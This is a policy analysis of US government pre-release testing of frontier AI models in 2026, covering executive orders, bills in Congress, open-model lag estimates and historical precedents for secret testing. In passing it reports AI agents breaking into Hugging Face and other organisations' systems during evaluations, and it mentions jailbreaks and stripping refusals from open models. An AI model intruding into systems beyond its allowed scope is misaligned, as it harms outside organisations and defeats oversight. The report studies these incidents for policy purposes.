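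GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is harder to judge. OpenAI had tightened its internal controls in response to the Hugging Face breach and its own findings about Astra, so government reviewers can't take credit for those tighter controls. Only differences between what OpenAI brought to the reviewers and what it released should count as effects of a review.

It is hard to tell from outside whether a test result changed a release. For example, keeping Astra's filters on for customers is a sensible response to the attacks Astra carried out in UK AISI's simulation. But OpenAI's models already had such filters in July, when UK AISI turned them off for its tests, so OpenAI would almost certainly have kept them anyway.

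### Licensing in all but name

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but within a month of signing it the administration had taken one frontier model off the market and had a say in who could use another first. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a blog post from the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, called this an involuntary licensing regime in practice. It added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

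The Center for American Progress similarly argued in August that the steps together amounted to licensing, though no single one did. It worried mainly that an administration choosing early users in secret could abuse that power, for example by favouring its own party's campaign organisation or holding back a company that competes with one the president's family has invested in. These examples are hypothetical, but published criteria would make both abuses much harder to get away with.

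OpenAI was legally free to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, which it would not have been under a real licensing law. But it had seen Anthropic lose two models a fortnight earlier, and the Center for American Progress reasonably treats this as an implied threat. Still, compliance doesn't prove that a company was coerced, and OpenAI may also have had other motives. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal commentary on the June order, argues that leading developers gain from partnering with the White House because they can help write the rules and protect their position against competitors. An OpenAI executive told Politico at the time that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

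Two cases in one month show that officials can hold up a release when they want to, but not that every release now needs approval.

If this is licensing, it is poorly suited to reducing threats, because developers can't fix problems in advance to meet unstated requirements. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the criteria were still unpublished in mid-October. The Fable case could also discourage reporting, because researchers who saw that one report led to hundreds of millions of users losing access to a model may hesitate to send the next one to the government.

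### The legal basis

Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme without one, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt.

Export controls have a firmer legal basis, because Congress has delegated the power to impose them to the executive. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export, which is how the June directive could apply to Anthropic's own employees.

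Export controls are an awkward way to stop a dangerous release, however, because American criminals can use a jailbreak just as foreign criminals can. The directive cut off everyone only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that could sort them would have been free to keep serving Americans without fixing the flaw.

Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, sent the administration nine questions about this on 3 August, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They accepted that officials might have been responding to real dangers, but complained that customers and allies who can't predict whether an American model will stay available will make other plans, perhaps by choosing a Chinese one. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

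The senators asked how officials would distinguish, after a test, between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the company can repair and a capability that creates unacceptable risk, and how a company could submit technical evidence or appeal. They also asked how the administration records changes it requests informally, especially when it mentions export controls as the alternative. Without such a record, nobody can later tell whether a release changed because of a test, an official's hunch or a political grudge.

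Some people who know Washington well, including Dean Ball, whom Steptoe quoted, couldn't tell at the time whether the Fable directive was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme hawkishness about national security.

### Rules, discretion or no review

Many of the critics want the government to have more power over releases, as long as Congress defines it. Anthropic said on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

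A coalition of advocacy groups was more concerned about companies' discretion. In a September letter published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, the groups urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. They pointed out that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

Lyons, writing in May for the American Enterprise Institute, opposed requiring any approval before a model's release. He argued that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, whereas a language model can receive an almost endless range of inputs. If developers can't predict their models' failures, a government certificate would give a false sense of security. Compliance costs would also burden start-ups most, which may be one reason large developers ask for licensing. He preferred to rely on companies' incentives and on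 lawsuits, from which industry standards could gradually emerge.

He is right about certificates, because a clean test is weak evidence of safety. But a test can be useful without certifying anything, as it was when CAISI found a way to take over ChatGPT Agent. Events the summer after he wrote also weakened the case for self-policing. Models from three major developers broke into other organisations' systems during safety evaluations, though none of the developers wanted this. Lawsuits come after the harm, which is a serious drawback when the harm could be very large. His point about start-ups is easier to address, because a law can exempt them.

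The main argument for leaving officials some discretion is speed. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5's release, whereas the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, took seven weeks just to get from a discussion draft to introduction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, described that as fast for Congress. Lawmakers also can't list every danger in advance, and officials may have intelligence they can't publish.

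These are good reasons for an emergency power, but weaker reasons for withholding an explanation from the company. Anthropic at first got only verbal evidence of the security problems it had to fix, which would not have helped it fix them faster.

### The bills in Congress

None of the main proposals for mandatory testing had become law by December 2026. They differ on who does the testing and on whether the government can stop a release because a review is incomplete, or only because it has found an emergency.

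Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want to require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department is a natural tester for weapons risks because it has nuclear experts with security clearances. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on AI legislation.

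The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would assign government reviews to the NSA and cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer argues outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews.

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

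Two proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Senator Warner's version, part of a policy framework he released in July, would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer announced the House version in November as an outline for a future bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

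Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report, says that under Anthropic's draft bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

| Proposal | Tester | Trigger | Deadline | Power to block | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department | Developer's systems pass a computing threshold | Testing before release | No release without federal testing | Not enacted |
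| American AI Security Act | NSA | First release or substantial modification of a covered model | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Release generally depends on carrying out NSA recommendations, unless the review is late | Introduced 10 November; in House committees |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent auditors | Size of developer; imminent catastrophic risk for an emergency order | Ongoing assessments | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Introduced 23 July; under revision |
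| SAFE AI Act (House version) | Outside reviewers | Frontier models | Checks before wide use | Emergency authority for serious and immediate danger | Outline only |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators registered with Commerce | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Evaluators report such a risk within 72 hours | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Draft shown to lawmakers |

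The June cases are a useful test of these designs. If Anthropic described the Amazon finding accurately, it was far from an imminent catastrophe, so neither the FRONTIER Act's emergency power nor Anthropic's draft would have justified suspending Fable 5. A high threshold would also prevent action on many findings that matter. For example, evidence that a model would considerably help a ransomware gang is a good reason to strengthen the model's safeguards, but it probably wouldn't qualify as an imminent catastrophe.

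The American AI Security Act addresses that gap better than the emergency powers do, because the developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. Its weakness is that a developer may go ahead if the government misses its deadline, so an overstretched NSA would let models through by default. Requiring developers to wait would delay useful models whenever the agency had a backlog.

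In June, OpenAI proposed its own plan for a federal gate on model releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argued that the plan would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to carry it out. It also suggested that, because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments might be faster and more independent than those from a new industry of private assessors.

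The workload may be manageable. If five developers each released a covered model every two months, an agency would conduct 30 reviews a year. At 30 days each, two or three would be running at any time, or about five if every review needed the extension. The number would rise quickly if regulators counted every new tool or retraining as a substantial modification. But the always-on agents that OpenAI built on Astra after its release might go unreviewed if regulators counted very few changes.

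These powers might not have changed what happened to GPT-5.6, because OpenAI agreed to a request from officials. Anthropic's draft would forbid every department from suspending a model on its own authority, but an official could still make a request and leave the company to guess what would happen if it refused. A law meant to replace informal pressure would also need to cover requests, for instance by requiring officials to put them in writing and give a reason.

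Overriding state law is another obstacle. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate negotiators' draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

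Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every member was present and every Democrat voted for a bill, supporters would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Some of the proposals have Republican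 sponsors, but a law that Trump strongly opposes looks unlikely before 2029. Until Congress passes a bill that he will sign, what happens after a bad test result will depend mostly on the developer and on how hard officials press it.

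## How much harm a delayed or restricted release prevents

If a test leads a developer to delay a model or limit who can use it, the harm prevented depends on how far behind open-weight models are and how much defenders repair before those models catch up. If a foreign developer has already published an equally capable open-weight model, attackers may use that instead, so holding back the American one prevents very little harm. If no such model will exist for several months, defenders can use the time to repair the systems that attackers would target.

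### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measured the gap with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number for general ability. The gap averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For hacking alone, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short exercises, on which GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. GLM-5.2 only matched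 Opus 4.5 there, which is almost seven months older. UK AISI trusts the network figure less, because it used few networks and couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled for lack of hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The testers also made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

CAISI has a mandate from the AI Action Plan to evaluate Chinese models. It treats the models as students sitting the same exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and CAISI fits both so that the chance of success is

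1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds at it half the time. A model's lag is roughly how long ago the leading American models had the same ability.

CAISI (2026) used this method to estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April, across hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. The benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report suggested a lag of only two months. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests beforehand and two of them were not public. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

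CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Open models may therefore be closer to the frontier in hacking than in most other subjects, which would limit the benefit of a federal scheme whose benchmark covers only hacking.

The lag also varies from one kind of hacking to another. In July the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview had managed 3 of 10 that spring. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance, though Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and Mythos Preview 22. The gap was much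 clearer when the testers asked for exploits against flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The best models managed to run code of their own choosing in about 20 of 41 cases, and Kimi K3 never did. A criminal would have had to wait perhaps three or four months for an open model that could sometimes break into a small, badly defended company's network, and longer for one that could exploit a modern browser.

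In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on its index of hacking ability, was six to seven months behind the frontier. Most of these estimates fall between four and eight months, so four months is a cautious figure for planning.

Many attackers don't need a frontier model. Joyce (2026), in *Testimony of Sandra Joyce*, told a House subcommittee that attackers were getting good results from weaker models by surrounding them with purpose-built software. Joyce also said Google had caught criminals using AI to find and exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Google helped the maker patch it before the criminals could carry out their planned mass attack. This was the only confirmed case Google had seen by June. Restricting a frontier model prevents only the harm it would have enabled beyond what attackers can already do with weaker models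 and purpose-built software.

### What Washington can do about foreign models

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by downloading them and running them on rented servers, when anyone else could already do the same. The institutes published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's target date for releasing the weights. That warning is of some use to defenders, but a voluntary American scheme gave neither institute any say over what Moonshot did next, and the White House framework reportedly excludes open models.

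The safeguards on these models are a weak substitute. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it. People who run the model themselves can also remove its refusals.

Chinese developers sometimes delay releases. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But two weeks gives everyone else little time to prepare, and a developer can't withdraw weights after releasing them.

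Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic quoted in the article replied that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. He is probably right about hospitals, and their slowness is the main reason to give such defenders an early start.

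### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) listed Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations.

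According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026), the NSA reportedly had the model in May while the civilian defenders at CISA lacked full access. Operators of critical infrastructure were still trying to get it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations on 2 June, including some in power, water and health care. Many of the operators with the most to lose thus started eight weeks after the first participants.

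Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May 2026 reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic was counting its own product's successes, but one partner has published similar results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* credits an early version of Mythos Preview with finding 271 vulnerabilities that the Firefox team fixed in version 150. The older Opus 4.6 had led to 22 such fixes in version 148. Mozilla fixed a total of 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

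Mozilla has a team dedicated to its own code, but much other important software depends on volunteers, and repairs to it were far slower. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Security researchers checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were that serious, while about 9% were not real flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). Patches took two weeks on average. Some maintainers couldn't keep up and asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

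The number of repairs overstates the harm prevented. A patch stops an attack only if somebody would otherwise have found and exploited the flaw, and nobody knows how often that would have happened. Defenders could also have found many of the flaws without Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a product that runs on publicly available models, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, mostly in their own code.

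Anthropic created this head start by voluntarily restricting the model two months before the executive order. Project Glasswing is good evidence that a restricted release can get a lot repaired, but it doesn't show that a federal test would have led to a restricted release.

### How many days the scheme adds

Early access provides part of the time defenders have with a model before attackers get an unrestricted copy. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders get a model 30 days before its public release and an open-weight equivalent appears 120 days after the release, in line with Epoch's four months. Defenders then have 150 days to use the model before attackers have an unrestricted copy. Early access accounts for 30 of those days, or a fifth. Defenders would have had the other 120 anyway, since they could have bought the model on release day, although the public version's filters might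 have blocked some of their work.

With a lag of eight months, the scheme's share falls to a ninth. With a lag of two months, it rises to a third.

Under the executive order, though, the first 30 days are reserved for the government, and private defenders can start only when the trusted partners receive the model.

The 30 days also have to come before the date on which the developer would otherwise have released the model. If the developer instead postpones the public release by 30 days, and Chinese developers keep to their own schedule, the open equivalent arrives 90 days after the release instead of 120. Defenders then have 120 days in total, the same as without the scheme. The postponement still delays access for attackers who might have broken the public version's safeguards, but it doesn't lengthen the defenders' head start.

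A delayed or restricted release would lengthen the head start if foreign developers needed the public version to catch up. They could, for example, use it for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, his testimony for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Mahmood (2026) cited Anthropic's report that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had drawn more than 16 million exchanges from its models. He argued that the Chinese lag is so steady that it suggests copying, because independent invention would be less regular. The lag might also be steady because Chinese developers read the same research and get good chips later. Mahmood acknowledged that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds them up. If the effect is large, restricting a model slows these developers as well as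 people who would misuse it.

Patching speed probably matters more than a delayed or restricted release. The 75 open-source patches came within 45 days of the launch, or about 50 a month if none came earlier. At that rate, maintainers would produce 200 patches in 120 days and 250 in 150, so the scheme's 30 days of early access would add 50. Doubling the rate would produce 400 in 120 days without early access. Paying for more maintainers may therefore reduce the threat more than extending the review.

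Anthropic had confirmed or reported 1,282 serious flaws that nobody had yet fixed, and patching them at 50 a month would take more than two years. This projection is pessimistic. Anthropic had probably missed some patches in its count, and it expected the pace to rise because most of its reports were still within the 90 days that the industry normally allows before publishing a flaw. But even at three times the pace, patching them all would take more than eight months, which is longer than most estimates of the lag.

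A patch also has to reach the machines that need it. Attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack machines that haven't installed it, and AI makes this much easier. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview used 18 recent Firefox patches to build 8 working attacks on unpatched copies without human help. It also built 8 from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public. In October Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding and patching flaws faster can therefore make slow updaters less safe for a while. Most computers get Firefox updates quickly, but a water utility may need to schedule a shutdown before it can install a patch.

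The 13-day limited preview of GPT-5.6 was short by comparison. If an open equivalent followed 120 days after the general launch, the preview provided about a tenth of the head start, and only to about 20 organisations. Defensive users of Mythos 5 lost at least two weeks to the June export-control order, though they could still work with weaker models. Federal intervention that month probably did not give defenders more time than it took away.

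### Dangers without a patch

Delaying a model that could help someone make a pathogen gives defenders little useful time, because vaccines take much longer to develop than software patches. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, even though their developers knew which virus they were fighting. An extra 30 days hardly matters on that timescale. A delay prevents biological harm mainly by keeping the model's help from would-be attackers while it lasts, and much of that benefit disappears when an open model can give the same help.

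Open models may already have reached the level of ability that first worried developers. Claude Opus 4's biology results worried Anthropic in May 2025. Epoch AI scores that model at 143 for general ability and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, at about 152. The comparison is only suggestive because these scores don't measure biological skill specifically, and UK AISI warned against applying its estimate of 4 to 7 months to anything but hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models did, but the test didn't check whether the answers were correct.

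Safeguards on American models could still prevent some harm after an equally capable open model exists. Someone with little technical skill is less likely to set up a large open model and remove its refusals than to ask a popular chatbot. A determined group with a competent programmer could do both without much difficulty. Delay and restriction therefore seem more useful against amateurs than against organised attackers, who are more likely to succeed.

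### Before the release

A check at release also comes too late for some dangers. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that it had spent the last few months scanning open-source software with Mythos Preview, which it had still not released to the public. Because the order ties testing to a planned release, a developer could use a powerful model internally for half a year before any tester saw it under the order. During that time an employee could misuse the model, or agents running on it could attack outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face breach. To reduce these risks, testers would need access inside the company, as METR had at Anthropic, once the company starts relying on a model for its own work.

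Defenders could also work with the model during the months when its developer is using it internally. In the timeline above, sharing it with them 90 days before release instead of 30 would lengthen their head start from 150 days to 210. But each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model gives spies another target.

Theft could eliminate the defenders' head start. The 120 days in the timeline apply only if attackers have to wait for an equivalent open model. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights when training finished would have the model before the defenders did, with no filters and no account to ban. It would probably keep its copy secret, so ordinary criminals would still have to wait, and the danger would be greatest for the networks its government wanted to attack.

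In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken more than 2,000 pages about Google's AI technology, including how its data centres work. Those pages aren't a trained model, but the case shows how much an insider can take. Mahmood also told the House committee that insiders believe foreign states regularly steal the weights of frontier models. His source was a 2025 report by the firm Gladstone AI, and the beliefs of unnamed insiders are weak evidence of how often such theft happens.

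Former officials gave the House Intelligence Committee a similar warning on 21 July 2026, at a hearing on threats to the country 25 years after the September 11 attacks. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported that Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, thought China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier AI companies. He wanted the government to rethink counterintelligence because it no longer holds all the important secrets. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said counterintelligence had "lagged way behind", partly because the fight against terrorism had diverted resources. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the targets had grown to include private companies.

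These are informed opinions, and Defense One's account mentions no confirmed theft of a frontier model. Still, stealing a model would help a foreign intelligence service far more than delaying its release by a few weeks would hinder it. Protection against theft would have to come from the company's own security and from federal help with counterintelligence. By the time of the hearing, the White House had told national-security agencies to help but, according to Defense One, had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one it had ordered for quantum computing.

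## What secrecy does to a testing programme

Testing AI in secret can keep attackers from learning which weaknesses the government knows about, but it can also hide a poor test, or a good one whose results officials ignored. American agencies have faced this trade-off before with ciphers, airports and nuclear power plants, and the outcomes varied widely.

### Two encryption standards

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) asked for a cipher that companies and agencies could use to protect unclassified data. IBM submitted a design, and the NSA reviewed it in secret. The resulting Data Encryption Standard (DES) became a federal standard in 1977. The design was public, but IBM didn't explain how it had chosen the substitution tables at the cipher's core, and many cryptographers suspected a hidden weakness.

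The tables were strong. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, an attack that traces how small differences between messages carry through a cipher. It broke several other ciphers but worked poorly against DES. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974 and had built the tables to resist it. IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed the attack. DES therefore protected its users against a technique that stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years.

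According to a declassified NSA history, the agency tried to get IBM to shorten the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so going from 64 to 56 made a search 256 times easier. The length was public, and critics objected at once. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, spent under $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a DES key in 56 hours. On average, a search would have taken the machine between four and five days, compared with more than three years for a 64-bit key.

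A shorter key helps an agency that wants to read other people's messages. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, but had convinced IBM that the shorter key was adequate.

The NSA had the same double role in a later standard, with a worse result. In 2006 NIST published several methods for generating the random numbers that encryption needs for unguessable keys. One of them, Dual_EC, came from the NSA. It relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and nobody explained where the recommended points had come from. At each step the generator has a secret number r. It outputs most of the digits of the point rQ and uses the point rP to set its next secret state. Suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

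d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP.

Whoever picks the generator's points can easily do it in a way that lets them know d, which is practically impossible for anyone else to find. Someone who knows d can take one output, try about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and work out the generator's later output.

In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, showed that Dual_EC could contain a trapdoor, but they could not show that the NSA had one. The standard stayed in force. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and later withdrew it.

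Others could exploit the design too. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks discovered unauthorized changes in its firewall software. Outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced the point Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC, presumably with one whose d the intruder knew. The intruder could then have read customers' encrypted traffic. In 2014 NIST's outside advisers had concluded that NIST may seek the NSA's advice but must be able to judge and reject it.

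### Airports and nuclear plants

For decades before 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration sent testers through airport checkpoints with fake weapons and bombs. GAO reported in 2000 that screeners had missed 13% of the dangerous objects in 1978 tests and 20% in 1987, and that performance was not improving. The agency also had a small undercover team that used more realistic methods. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time and that his superiors had done little about it.

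After the September 11 attacks, screeners became federal employees, but they continued to fail tests. In 2015 ABC News reported the leaked results of a classified investigation in which undercover testers from the Homeland Security inspector general's office got fake weapons or explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts. The department responded the same day by moving the acting head of the screening agency to another job and announcing retraining and new equipment checks, some of which it said had already begun. Two years later ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80% in a new round of tests, a modest improvement on the 96% in 2015.

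Security testing at nuclear plants came closer to a workable arrangement. During the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, staged mock attacks on them. It found serious weaknesses at almost half the plants it tested, even though the guards knew in advance when each attack would come. The commission tried to end the programme in 1998 and restored it after an employee's objections became public.

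The Energy Policy Act of 2005 then required the exercises at each plant at least once every three years. The strength of the force a plant must repel is secret, and so are the details of any weakness. But the NRC must report to Congress each year in both a classified and a public version. The public version gives the number of exercises and how many ended with the attackers destroying, in simulation, a complete set of equipment needed to keep the reactor safe. A plant that fails must add protection promptly, usually before the inspectors leave.

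The exercises have had conflicts of interest. In 2004 the industry hired Wackenhut, which guarded about half the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers. GAO found in 2006 that the NRC's process made the secret attack standard appear to reflect not only the terrorist threat but also what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against.

Secrecy about methods did little damage in any of these cases. The reasoning behind the DES tables and the weak points of particular reactors stayed secret, which probably made people safer. The damage came when the reviewing agency could gain from a weakness, as with the DES key and Dual_EC, or when nobody had to act on a bad result, as at the airports. Outsiders could read both encryption standards, so they found the problems quickly, but they couldn't make anyone fix them. The nuclear exercises are the only case here where a failed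 test legally required someone to make a repair.

Federal AI testing now has some secret methods, mostly secret results and no duty to fix the problems found, so it looks more like the airport tests than the nuclear exercises. One advantage over the airport tests is that outsiders can examine a model once it is on sale. But they cannot do this in the weeks before release, or with a model like Mythos 5, which only selected partners may use.

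### The end of the public reports

Federal testers used to publish more. In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published results from joint pre-release tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model.

In June 2026, within days of Executive Order 14409, administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this from unnamed sources, in a story Hindustan Times also ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. White House officials had also told it to take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and described AI policy as a joint effort of many agencies, but her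 quoted statement did not address the halt.

Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). But the article's statement that the centre has stopped publishing its research is too broad. CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, more than a month after the reported order. In late November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for public comments on the centre's draft guidance on measuring how much a model helps its user.

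The centre seems to have stopped publishing results for American models. That summer it published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, both Chinese models. A hospital or bank can therefore learn from a federal agency how well Kimi K3 hacks, but it has to rely on OpenAI, private evaluators and the British government for the same information about GPT-6 Astra, which it is more likely to buy.

The British results may also become scarcer. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cited a Politico report that Cairncross's office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems first and had followed this policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and said the model was available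 only to some American organisations. UK AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Waiting a few days for the American tests would do little harm. But if the federal review took the full 30 days and the release followed soon after, British testers would have almost no time to find a flaw while the developer could still fix it easily. UK AISI has found many such flaws, so the delay could well reduce safety by more than the federal review improves it.

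Publishing a test also lets other people judge how good it was. UK AISI disclosed the setup error in Zero Energy and the lack of active defenders, so readers could discount the result accordingly. Few people can do that with a classified score. CBS News noted that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of federal reviews, or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the review of Astra "productive", which may well be accurate but doesn't tell anyone what the reviewers found or what OpenAI changed.

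### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the White House framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to government records unless an exemption applies. It sued the agencies on 1 September in the federal court in Washington. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the participants' names, the terms they agreed to, the criteria for access to models and the legal authority for the programme, but not the classified benchmark or threshold.

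Agencies have ten days to decide whether a FOIA request deserves fast handling. Protect Democracy (2026) told the court that Cairncross's office replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because it had few resources to find and review the records. In its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the group asked the court to order the agencies to speed up. It argued that a new frontier model comes out every few weeks or months, so by the end of an ordinary lawsuit the government would have reviewed several more under rules the public had not seen.

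Protect Democracy's page on the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), lists no filing after 1 September and no ruling. Even if the group wins, it might not get the framework. The injunction would make the agencies process the requests quickly, but they could still withhold records under an exemption, such as the one for confidential business information.

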